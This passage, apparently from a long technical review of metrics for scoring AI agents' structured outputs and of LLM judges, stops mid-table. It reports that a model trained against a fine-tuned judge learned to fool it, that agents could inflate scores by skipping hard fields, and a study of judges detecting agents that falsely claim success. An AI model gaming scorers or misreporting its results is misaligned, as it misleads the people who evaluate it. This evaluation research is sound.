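An agent can return the right field with the wrong value, for example by averaging glucose over the wrong hours. Cui and colleagues therefore report F1 for the agent's choice of functions, and so of fields, and value accuracy for the numbers. On the template questions, the two scores rank the agents differently:

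| Agent | F1 | Value accuracy | F1 × value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates the F1 each agent would get if a field counted only when its value was also right. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four but the lowest combined score. The other three agents' combined scores are too close to rank, given the judge's error.

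Value accuracy covers only the fields that the agent returned, so it doesn't penalize missing ones. An agent could raise its value accuracy by skipping difficult fields. When Cui and colleagues removed the agent's first stage, which rewrites vague questions, F1 on users' questions fell from 0.64 to 0.45, but value accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.82.

*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* avoids this by always reporting three numbers. The similarity score covers the fields where both the agent and the ground truth have a value. The factual rate is the share of the agent's values for which the ground truth also has a value, and the completeness rate is the share of ground-truth values for which the agent also has one. Neither rate depends on whether the two values agree. For the 100 fields above, the factual rate is 34/35 (0.97) and the completeness rate is 34/39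 (0.87), which shows that this agent omits more values than it invents.

### Fields that are empty on both sides

Counting the 60 shared absences as successes raises the example's accuracy from 75% to 90%, but it also rewards agents for leaving fields empty. An agent that left all 100 fields empty would score 61%, because 61 of them are empty in the ground truth, whereas it would score zero if shared absences were excluded.

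Published studies disagree on how to score a field that is empty in both the model's output and the ground truth. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 extract details from 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations and compared them with human reviewers' answers. They scored such fields 1.0. Rao and colleagues leave them out of their drug data scores because they consider a shared absence uninformative about extraction quality.

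Cinar and colleagues were surprised that free-text fields scored slightly higher on average than single-choice fields (85.0% against 84.0% for GPT-5). They attribute this to simple content, such as country names, but the scoring of empty fields may explain it. Many of the free-text fields only follow up a yes-or-no question, such as the name of the reporting protocol if the paper used one. If the answer is no, the agent's output and the ground truth can both leave the name empty, and the field scores 1.0.

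*Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based program that splits German legal citations into parts. One part, a letter that marks a subdivision of a law, appears only 29 times in 2,944 citations. The program was right about the letter in 99.7% of citations, counting those where it correctly returned no letter. Its F1 for the letter, which ignores these shared absences, was 80.0%. A program that never returned a letter would be right in at least 99.0% of citations.

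Still, leaving a field empty can be both correct and difficult. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) treats extracting nothing from a paper without data as a desired outcome. *ExtractBench*, from the software company LlamaIndex, includes crowded forms on which systems tend to invent values for blank fields. *ExtractBench* credits a correct null in both precision and recall, which would raise the example's F1 from 0.81 to 0.90.

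Reporting the two abilities separately is better than choosing between them. In the example, the agent gave the right value for 30 of the 39 fields that have one, and correctly left 60 of the other 61 empty.

### Does a wrong value count once or twice?

The formulas above count a wrong value against both precision and recall, because the agent returned a false value and failed to return the true one. Rao and colleagues count it only against precision when they score fields. Under their rule, the example's recall rises from 0.77 to 0.86 and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.86.

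Recall can look perfect despite many errors if wrong values count only against precision. In one study, for the field recording the concentration at which a drug had its greatest effect, the system returned 18 correct values and 11 wrong or spurious ones. Precision was 0.62, but recall was 1.00.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of facts extracted from hospital discharge notes, uses an unusual definition of "accuracy": the correct items divided by the correct items plus all errors. This formula excludes shared absences and gives 0.75 in the example. The study also drops any item that clinicians marked as ambiguous. Dropping these items is fair if the source is unclear, but a score should come with the number of dropped items, since a judge that often answers "unclear" could remove the hardest cases.

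### Fields, records and whole outputs

A scorer can give credit for each correct field, for each record in which every field is correct, or only for an output with no errors. The stricter levels magnify small error rates. If each of five fields in a record has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole record has a 77% chance. For a table the size of *WideSearch*'s concert table, which has 2,665 cells, even 99.9% accuracy per cell would give only a 7% chance of a perfect table.

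*Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at all three levels for a team of agents on *WideSearch*. The system's F1 was 80.1% for cells and 63.5% for rows, and 38.5% of its tables were perfect.

The level can also change which agent looks better. In the same comparison, Kimi K2, working alone, had a cell F1 of 54.4%, against 33.3% for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini produced perfect tables in 4.0% of tasks and Kimi K2 in 1.1%. With 200 tasks, that is about eight tables against two, so the reversal could be due to chance. All-or-nothing scores suit outputs that nobody will check or repair, but they need many tasks to tell weak agents apart.

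Record-level scores also depend on which fields must match for two records to count as the same. Rao and colleagues compared a drug database, PROTAC-DB, with expert annotations. When a match required the same compound, target protein, recruiter protein, type of test and cell line, the database's F1 was 0. When it required only the first three, F1 was 0.69. Most of the database's entries don't give the type of test or the cell line.

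Field scores that cover only matched records can also mislead, because they leave out the records a prompt missed. Rao and colleagues' original prompt had a field F1 of 0.96, higher than the 0.89 of a prompt improved by an automatic method called GEPA. But the original prompt found only 52% of the records, while GEPA's found 85%.

### Partial credit

Some fields contain several items, and an agent may find only some of them. Cinar and colleagues use the Jaccard index for fields with several choices, which divides the number of shared items by the number of different items in both answers:

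$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the reviewers listed calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation, and the model listed only calibration and validation, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. An all-or-nothing rule would give 0.

For free text, Cinar and colleagues instead divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter answer, a measure called the overlap coefficient. This avoids penalising a model for shortening a long citation, but it is easy to exploit. If the true country is Kenya and the model lists Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, the overlap coefficient is 1.0, while the Jaccard index is 0.33. Cinar and colleagues warn that scores from the two measures are not directly comparable, although their average for each paper combines both.

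### Averaging over values or over documents

A scorer can pool all the verdicts and calculate one score (a micro-average), or score each document and average the results (a macro-average). Suppose an agent finds 45 of 90 records in a long paper and all 10 in a short one. Pooling gives a recall of 55/100, or 0.55, while averaging the two papers' recalls, 0.5 and 1.0, gives 0.75.

Rao and colleagues' original prompt shows a similar gap. Its record F1 over seven papers was 0.63 when pooled and 0.81 when averaged across papers, presumably because it did worst on papers with many records. Pooling also lets one document dominate the score. In a later test on 15 papers, 24 of the system's 29 missed records came from one paper with a dense supplementary table.

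Pooling the verdicts from all documents suits someone who wants to know how much of a finished database is right, while averaging the scores of individual documents better describes what to expect from the next document.

### Outputs that code cannot read

An agent sometimes returns broken JSON or nothing, and the scorer then has no fields to compare. Ferguson and colleagues had six models, all from 2025, extract data from 35 documents. Only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, and 72.9% of the fields in those outputs passed. When every field of an invalid output counted as a failure, the pass rate was 4.6% (844 of 18,516 fields).

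Neither figure is a good summary. Ferguson and colleagues point out that the higher one covers mostly easy documents. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate among valid outputs, 80.4%, but only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid, and 10 of those came from loan contracts, the easiest type. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.7% on its 25 valid outputs and passed far more fields overall.

The lower figure depends largely on company financial reports, which have 369 fields each and make up 84% of the total. No model produced valid output for any of them. Without these reports, the pass rate is 28.0%. Averaging the pass rates of all five document types gives 21.6%.

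Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had an extra comma that strict JSON parsers reject, and 20 occurred because Anthropic's service refused documents of more than 100 pages. Both kinds of failure matter to a customer who needs a working system, but they are weak evidence of how well a model reads a contract.

Cinar and colleagues repaired malformed JSON outputs before scoring. Their software first tried to read the JSON as it was, then fixed brackets, quotation marks and commas by rule. If that failed, a small language model corrected the formatting, with instructions to change nothing else. All 536 papers ended up with a valid output. Repair by rule is safe if the deployed system will do the same, but repair by a language model needs a check that the values haven't changed.

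*Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* replaces any output that breaks the required structure with an empty table. When counts are pooled across documents, this lowers recall but not precision, because an empty table contains no wrong rows. An agent that breaks the structure on every difficult document can therefore still have high precision.

*ElectroChemLLM* (2026), which extracts battery and other electrochemical data from papers, handles missing outputs sensibly. Its main score includes the items the system failed to extract, and a separate score covers only the cases in which the system returned something. Reporting the share of valid outputs as well would let readers see whether an agent mostly fails to answer or mostly answers wrongly.

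### Who should do the counting?

Cui and colleagues have their judge output its own field counts. Rao and colleagues use a language model only to give a yes-or-no answer on whether two terms mean the same thing, and they calculate the scores with code.

For structured outputs, it is better to have the language model label each field and code count the labels. Counting is easy for code, but a language model can lose track in a long list. A wrong total can distort precision, recall and F1 at once, whereas a wrong label changes the verdict on only one field. If the model also does the counting and its precision differs from a human reviewer's, a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the model paired the wrong fields or miscounted.

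Labels are also easier to check than a bare total, because a reviewer can correct them one by one. Rao and colleagues store each yes-or-no decision and reuse it in later runs, so the same pair of terms always gets the same verdict. Experts reviewed every stored decision about terms that didn't match exactly and corrected the wrong ones.

Once the fields are aligned, the judge needs to label only the text values that code can't compare. This weakens the main argument for letting the judge do the counting, which is that a label for every field makes its reply long and expensive.

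## Do judges score more accurately than fixed rules?

The most direct comparison comes from Merkle, an analytics firm that built one of the scorers it tested. Serrao and colleagues took 150 questions that an agent had answered by querying the databases of Merkle's financial services and retail clients. Three of the firm's senior data specialists independently passed or failed each answer, and the majority verdict became the standard. All three agreed on 123 answers. The team then tested how well eight automatic scorers reproduced the majority verdicts. The scorers included a hybrid, a judge used alone, and several adapted from public benchmarks.

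### A model maps the columns and code compares the cells

The hybrid works in two stages. In the first, a language model receives the user's question, both database queries and up to 100 rows of each result table. It maps the columns, picks the ones that identify each row and suggests a tolerance. It can also mark columns for the code to ignore.

The same reply also contains the model's own score for how well the tables match, which Serrao and colleagues use as the "judge alone". The comparison is unusually well controlled because both scorers use the same call to the same model and differ only in whether the model or the code determines the final score.

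In the second stage, code renames the columns, pairs the rows that have the same identifying values, and compares the remaining cells. A numerical cell with true value $t$ and agent's value $a$ matches if

$$\frac{|a - t|}{\max(|a|,\ |t|,\ 10^{-10})} \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the model's suggested tolerance, or 0.01 if it gave none. The tolerance is thus a share of the larger value, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. Dates must be the same after conversion to a common format. Text must be identical apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. Two nulls match, but a null never matches a value, not even zero.

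A row's score is the share of its cells that match, and the table's score is the average over all rows. A row that appears in only one table scores 0. The shop owner's output, treated as a one-row table, would score 2/3 because the revenue and the orders match but the null in `returns` does not match the true 0.

The published algorithm can give an incomplete table a perfect score when the model finds no identifying columns. In that case, the code goes through the correct rows in order, pairs each with the most similar remaining row in the agent's table, and stops when the agent's rows run out. It averages only over these pairs, so if the correct table has ten rows and the agent returns only the first, the score is 1.0. The nine missing rows appear only in a separate count. With an identifying column, the same output would score 0.1.

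### Which scorer agreed best with the experts?

| Scorer | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.717 | 81.5% | 93.1% | 17 | 4 |
| Judge alone | 0.621 | 98.9% | 58.6% | 1 | 24 |
| Strict matching of results | 0.214 | 26.1% | 100% | 68 | 0 |
| Comparison of query text | 0.235 | 97.8% | 22.4% | 2 | 45 |

The last two columns are our calculations from the paper's percentages, which imply that the experts passed 92 answers and failed 58.

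The strict scorer, which the team adapted from the Spider 2.0 benchmark, never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about three-quarters of the right ones. It marked 16% of the agent's answers correct, while the experts marked 61% correct, the hybrid 53% and the judge 77%.

Rules can also be too lenient. The scorer in the last row, an adaptation of a benchmark called Dr. Spider, compares the text of the two queries but not their results. It passed 45 of the 58 wrong answers. Scorers that use a language model can be inaccurate too. An adaptation of EvalAssist, an IBM tool for setting up judges, had a kappa of only 0.355.

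The hybrid had the highest kappa, but its lead over the judge alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.245). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.066 to 0.257, so the judge could be slightly better. The hybrid made 21 errors and the judge made 25. The hybrid's lead over the other six scorers is significant.

The judge and the hybrid differ much more clearly in the kinds of error they make. The judge accepted almost all the right answers, but it also accepted 24 of the 58 wrong ones. The hybrid rejected most of the wrong answers, along with 17 right ones. If a false pass does as much harm as a false fail, the hybrid is slightly better. The judge is better only if a false pass does less than 0.8 times as much harm as a false fail.

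Which scorer makes fewer errors also depends on how often the agent is right. If the sensitivities and specificities stayed the same, the two scorers would make equally many errors for an agent that is right about 66% of the time. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the hybrid would err on about 17% of answers and the judge on only about 5%, because there would be few wrong answers for the judge to accept. But the judge would still accept four in ten of those wrong answers, which is a serious fault if the evaluation is meant to find them.

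### How far does this comparison reach?

The judge may be lenient partly because it sees only part of a long table. If a table has 500 rows and the error is in row 150, the judge never sees the error, while the code compares every row. The hybrid might reject right answers when the agent adds a harmless extra column. If the model does not list that column among those to ignore, the algorithm counts every cell in it as a mismatch.

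Serrao and colleagues do not state what score counts as a pass. Raising the cut-off reduces false passes but increases false fails, so a judge with a higher cut-off might produce errors more like the hybrid's. The two error patterns may therefore depend on the cut-off as well as the method.

The benchmark-based scorers were also at a disadvantage. The team could not rerun the queries because of client confidentiality, so it applied its own adaptations to stored results. The team warns that the strict scorer's low kappa reflects one component in isolation and should not be taken as a judgment of Spider 2.0. The firm also supplied the questions, the annotators and the winning scorer, and has not released the data.

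A judge alone has done better on other data. FLEX, an earlier judge for database queries, agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.87 on two academic benchmarks. Serrao and colleagues point out that the correct queries in those benchmarks produce the same column names as the agent's, which removes one of the main difficulties. They did not test FLEX on Merkle's data because its software works only with those benchmarks.

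### Right answers that rules reject

Larger samples come from mathematics and science, where a scorer compares an agent's final answer with a reference answer. This is similar to comparing one field of a structured output. The main question is how often fixed rules reject a correct answer because it is written differently, such as 45° instead of π/4.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three rule-based scorers on answers from a model with 32 billion parameters. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. The simplest scorer, which mostly compares strings, recognised an average of 86% of the right answers across four datasets, and this is the study's headline figure. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and recognised 92% and 93%, so better code cut the number of right answers rejected by about half without using a judge.

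All three did much worse on questions from physics, finance and other fields, where answers are less uniform. They marked only 35%, 58% and 47% of the right answers as correct.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based scorer had marked wrong and had two language models check each one. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all responses as the abstract describes it. The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in either the submitted or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

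The team reviewed 200 of the recovered answers by hand and found one mistake. This supports treating the 38.5% as a minimum. The team sampled only answers that both models had accepted, so the review does not show how many right answers one or both models missed.

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap, on physics olympiad problems. Its scorer has separate rules for nine types of answer, including numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases, and sends every answer the rules reject to a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 6,720 answers from a small model, the rules accepted 739. The judge accepted another 1,753 and rejected 4,228. The rules therefore accounted for 29.65% of the 2,492 accepted answers. With rules alone, the model's accuracy would have been 11% instead of 37%.

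That calculation assumes that the judge's verdicts are all correct and that the rules never accept a wrong answer. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the conclusion does not depend on a perfect judge. Even if half of the 1,753 answers the judge accepted were wrong, the rules would have accepted only 46% of the right ones.

Part of the gap comes from missing rules. Chen and colleagues report that the judge recovered answers including numbers within tolerance, rearranged equations, and different symbols for the same physical constant. A tolerance takes one line of code, but recognising every rearrangement of an equation is much harder. The two stages agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice and true-or-false answers.

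In all three studies, language models supplied the labels that the rules were measured against, which could favour judges. The risk is smallest in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human reviewers (kappa of 0.93 on 1,000 examples).

### When the answer is a plain integer

Rules and judges agree almost completely when there is only one sensible way to write the answer. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used GPT-5 to judge answers to the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam. To check its verdicts, they also applied fixed rules to the questions with integer answers. The two methods gave the same verdict on 99.31% of 70,431 answers.

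Most of the 483 disagreements seem to come from mistakes by the rules. Before code can compare two integers, it has to find the final answer in the model's reply. This was easy in 44,982 cases, where the reply marked the answer clearly or contained nothing else, and the rules and the judge disagreed on only 20 of them. In the other 25,449, the code had to look for a number near a phrase such as "the answer is" or on the last line. The rules and the judge disagreed on 463 of these, typically because the code had picked up an intermediate result from a long calculation.

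The 99.31% also leaves out the replies in which the code found no answer. The rules could not score these replies, which made up about a quarter of the 95,072 replies to the integer questions. The judge could still score them, but Park and colleagues had nothing to check its verdicts against, either for these replies or for the 112 questions with fractions or expressions as answers.

Structured outputs mostly avoid this problem. When an agent returns `"orders": 412`, code can find the answer by its field name. A judge therefore adds little for integers, codes, dates and fixed categories in valid JSON once the fields are aligned. The evidence for judges is strongest for names, descriptions and other values that people can write in many ways.

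### Rules first, then a judge

A cascade applies the rules first and sends only the answers they reject to a judge. This is the arrangement in *StudyBench* and *TinyV*. It accepts an answer if either the rules or the judge accept it. If the rules recognise a share $r$ of the right answers, and the judge recognises a share $j$ of those the rules missed, the cascade's sensitivity is

$$s = r + (1 - r)\,j$$

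On one dataset in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the rules recognised 93.5% of the right answers, and a judge trained for this task recognised 80% of the rest. The formula gives 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.80 = 0.987, which equals the measured sensitivity of the two together.

The study tested several judges with and without the rules. The figures below are averages over its four mathematics datasets. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

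| Scorer | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| General model, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Same model after the rules | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| General model, 7 billion parameters | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Same model after the rules | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Judge trained for checking, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Same judge after the rules | 99.1% | 98.8% |

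Neither general model did better than the rules on its own, and the smaller one did much worse, partly because it overcomplicated simple comparisons. Adding the rules raised the sensitivity of all three judges. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are very small by current standards, so a stronger judge would probably gain less from the rules.

The precision figures make the judges look safer than they are, because they include the easy answers that the rules would have accepted anyway. When the smallest model accepted an answer that the rules had rejected, it was right only 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained judge.

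A cascade cannot correct a false pass by the rules, because only the answers they reject go to the judge. The order of the components matters because the judge can also accept a wrong answer that the rules correctly rejected. If Merkle had applied its strict matching first and sent the rejected answers to its judge, all 58 wrong answers would have reached the judge, which would have accepted the same 24 as before. The cascade would have saved some model calls but prevented none of the judge's false passes. The hybrid had only four false passes because the code made the final decision.

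The cascade also works field by field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) evaluated references in BibTeX, a format that stores a publication's author, title, year and other details in named fields. (This is a different Rao from the one who led the work on drug data.) Three models with web search each produced an entry for each of 931 papers, giving about 23,000 field values to score. The scoring uses fixed rules to match fields and a judge to adjudicate.

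A paper may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with a different year or venue. Rao and Callison-Burch's ground truth therefore includes the details of every version that someone could reasonably cite. Of the 997 papers they first sampled, 134 had more than one such version. With these details, code can accept a correct preprint entry without a judge having to decide whether its differences from the published version matter.

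A scorer that accepts more than one version of a paper must compare the whole entry with one version at a time. If it checks each field against every version separately, an agent could combine the preprint's year with the final article's journal, and both fields would pass even though no version has both.

### Leaving the judge out

Some teams use rules alone even though they know the rules reject some right answers, most often because they use the scores as rewards to train a model. The model can learn to produce whatever the scorer accepts, and judges are easier to exploit than code. Chen and colleagues therefore use the judge for published scores but only the rules for training, even though they measured how many right answers the rules reject.

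*From Accuracy to Robustness* trained the same model with each kind of reward. The average benchmark score was 57.3% with the cascade and 55.0% with rules alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the small judge to be more accurate, the model learned to fool it and averaged only 55.6%. A judge that scores a fixed set of answers more accurately may not provide better rewards for training.

When scores are used only for evaluation and not for training, whether fixed rules are enough depends on the data. Tenckhoff and colleagues could score their support requests and equipment loans with code because the schema fixed the field names and types. If an agent chooses its own column names, as Merkle's does, the scorer needs some way to match them to the ground truth first.

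### Cost

The main drawback of rules is the time people spend writing and maintaining them, which increases with the number of valid forms an answer can take.

The time a judge adds to training depends on how much it writes and how often it runs. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, adding a small judge that reasons before each verdict increased training time by 25.7%. The judge in *TinyV* is about the same size but returns only "True" or "False", and it added 6%. The set-ups differ, so the length of the reply may not explain the whole gap. However, *TinyV* also reports that a version of its judge that reasons first was too slow for training.

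A cascade saves more judge calls when the rules accept more answers. If an agent is right 90% of the time and the rules accept 93% of its right answers, only about 16% of answers reach the judge. In *StudyBench*, 89% of answers reached the judge because the model was usually wrong and the rules were strict. About 70% of the judge's calls confirmed that an answer was wrong.

Merkle's hybrid is no cheaper than its judge, since both need the same model call. But the reply describes columns rather than cells, so it should stay short even for a long table. A judge that returned a verdict for every cell would have to output far more text.

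Combining several judgments in one call can also reduce evaluation time. When Serrao and colleagues combined their separate ratings of the agent's written replies, evaluation time fell by about 65% and the average score changed by less than 0.03 in a test of 50 cases. They did not test whether this saves as much time when comparing tables.

### Repeatability and auditing

A judge can score the same output differently from one run to the next, which fixed rules never do. Merkle's hybrid is partly repeatable, because only the model's reply in the first stage can change between runs. Serrao and colleagues did not measure how much the column mappings vary.

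Storing the mappings, as the team advises, helps less when comparing two versions of an agent, because the new version produces new tables that the model also has to map. A change in the score could then come from the agent or from the mapping. Reusing the stored mapping whenever the column names are unchanged can reduce this risk.

The stored mapping also makes errors easier to trace. If the hybrid gives a good answer a low score, a reviewer can check whether the model paired the wrong columns, set too small a tolerance or chose the wrong identifying column, then correct the mistake and run the code again. When a judge returns only a score, the reviewer has to repeat the comparison to find the error. Even if a judge explains its score, it may not have compared every cell.

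Rules are the easiest to audit because anyone can read them, but a mistake in a rule affects every output in the same way. For example, *KCSAT-ML* used code that looked for answers on the last line, and Park and colleagues found the code's errors by comparing it with a judge.

People can also use disagreements between two scorers to decide which answers to review. On Merkle's data, the error counts imply that the hybrid and the judge disagreed on between 36 and 46 of the 150 answers. They could both have been wrong on at most five answers, with one false fail and four false passes. Reviewing only the disagreements would therefore have reduced the errors from more than 20 to five or fewer, provided the reviewers reached the same verdicts as the original experts.

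## In what ways do judges go wrong?

Most research on why LLM judges make errors uses short answers, written feedback or long agent logs. Whether a finding also applies to dictionaries and tables depends on what causes the error.

### Facts from training can override the ground truth

A judge may rely on facts it learned in training even when they contradict the ground truth. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen judges for this by giving them false reference answers. They took questions about general knowledge, science and current facts from four datasets. Each question had two references, the original and a false replacement, and two one-sentence answers, one matching each reference. The judge had to accept an answer if it matched the reference provided and reject it otherwise.

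One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan and the replacement is Bing Russell. When GPT-4o received the replacement and an answer that also named Bing Russell, its output said that the two agreed but still marked the answer incorrect because the real enemy is Shere Khan.

For $N$ questions, accuracy with either kind of reference is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{matching answers accepted} + \text{other answers rejected}}{2N}$$

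A judge that always follows the reference is 100% accurate with both kinds. The table shows results for science questions with random replacements, taken from other questions with the same type of answer. The last two columns apply to the false references.

| Judge | Original reference | False reference | Change in points | Matching answers accepted | Other answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
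| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | -48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | -41.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | -49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | -13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | -40.0 | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | -2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(The paper's figures for the larger Qwen reasoning model don't quite add up.)

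GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference (false fails). The reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, mostly erred by accepting answers that were true in the real world but contradicted the reference (false passes). In ordinary use, where the ground truth is usually right, this kind of false pass is most likely when the agent and the judge have learned the same wrong fact.

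Lee and colleagues argue that the problem persists as models grow, and within some model families it does. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen3-30B lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen3-4B. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of its eight tests, so the flaw is not inherent to language model judges. Training models to reason may partly explain GPT-5's small losses, although it helped the smaller Qwen model much less than the larger one. The study tested no model newer than GPT-5.

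The judges ignored false references more often when the references named famous people, and when the question was about a fact that never changes. When the false reference matched the judge's own answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests the problem should be rare for private data, because no model has learned a particular shop's revenue or a stranger's glucose levels. Tables of public facts, such as concert dates, are more likely to be affected. The study covers only sentence-length answers, so neither prediction has been tested directly on structured outputs.

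Prompting helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

Another possible remedy is to withhold the question, since a judge can often compare two values without it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found some indirect support for this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A judge without any reference wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question, but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. They suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and compare against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, which could account for some of the gap. However, a judge without the question can't recognise when a vague question has two fair readings.

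### When the ground truth is wrong

A judge that overrules the ground truth is sometimes right. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report that every public benchmark of structured outputs they examined contained many wrong or inconsistent ground-truth answers. They give examples from financial news, lease contracts and texts containing personal data, but no error rates. In the financial dataset, the ground truth included a kind of value for one text but omitted it for an equivalent one. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, whose software detects such errors.

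Published error rates vary widely. *SALUS* (2026) cites two audits of BIRD, a benchmark of database questions. One found 106 errors (6.9%) and the other found 768 (50.1%). Both percentages are of about 1,530 questions, so either the auditors had very different standards or one of them missed most of the errors.

Some ground truths contain far fewer errors. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a benchmark for extracting financial data in several languages, two experts reviewed a tenth of the items. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, and the corrections changed models' scores by at most 1.4 points.

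A ground truth can also be incomplete. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) used language models to re-examine facts that two extraction models had supposedly got wrong. The language models, whose labels no human checked, classified 20.5% of one extraction model's errors and 15.8% of the other's as facts that the document supports but the ground truth omits.

Even so, the judge should score against the ground truth as given and flag any values that look wrong in a separate field. Suppose 50 of 1,000 values in the ground truth are wrong. A perfect agent then scores 95% with a judge that follows the ground truth and 97.5% with one that overrules half of the mistakes without reporting them. The second score is closer to the agent's true accuracy, but nobody can tell which values the judge overruled, and it may overrule different ones for the next agent. If the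 judge flags the values instead, a person can correct the ground truth and rescore every agent by the same standard.

Reviewing only an agent's failures introduces a bias. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, looked for benchmark errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. This search finds errors efficiently, but it can only raise that system's score, and it misses cases where the system matched a wrong ground truth. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown. It also documents about 95 disputed answers that it left unchanged because it could not prove them wrong.

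For public facts, a scorer can look up evidence when the agent's answer and the ground truth disagree. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a scorer for short answers that accepts any answer matching the reference and checks the rest against notes from Wikipedia. Its average error, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best judge that saw only the references. The improvement came from answers that the dataset's labels had marked wrong, many of them unfairly. On answers labelled right, the reference-only judge did better. Wikipedia doesn't cover private records, so the equivalent there would be to check the source document or database.

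### Leniency

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily judges accept bad work. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the judges had sensitivity above 96% but specificity below 25%, so they accepted nearly all the valid feedback and more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

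A simple agreement rate would hide this. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% agrees with the experts 91% of the time, because only 7.5% of the feedback is invalid. It marks 94% of the feedback as valid, close to the true 92.5%. But if only half of another system's feedback is valid, the same judge marks 85.5% of it as valid. The measured difference between the two systems is then about 9 points, when the true difference is 42.5.

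A majority vote of all fourteen judges did not help, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any feedback that at least four judges considered invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, they needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold.

These judges had to work out what was wrong with each program without a correct answer to compare it with. Comparing a field with a known value is easier, and the judge can then be too strict rather than too lenient. When a judge in Feng and colleagues' study compared 624 short answers with references, it made 5 false passes and 66 false fails, mostly because the references were incomplete. But Merkle's judge was lenient even though it was given the correct results, so a ground truth does not reliably prevent leniency.

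Judges can also go wrong when the output is structured. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked judges to detect agents that falsely reported success. In one test, the judges saw only a list of the agent's software calls and, as with the student programs, had no ground truth. The measure was the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.394, and only 0.537 with a checklist explaining that calls that only read data can't complete a task that requires changing it.

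Some judges even accept answers with no content, as Gupta and Joshi report.

### Missing context

A judge can't detect a contradiction with a document it hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. In three attempts, a judge that saw only this reply found no error. When it also saw the sources, it flagged the reply.

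The team tested three judges with and without the source on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 50%) rose from 56.5–58.7% without the source to 77.5–79.5% with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for the most expensive judge as for the cheapest did not make up for the missing source.

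Whether a correct reference can replace the source depends on how many answers are acceptable:

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
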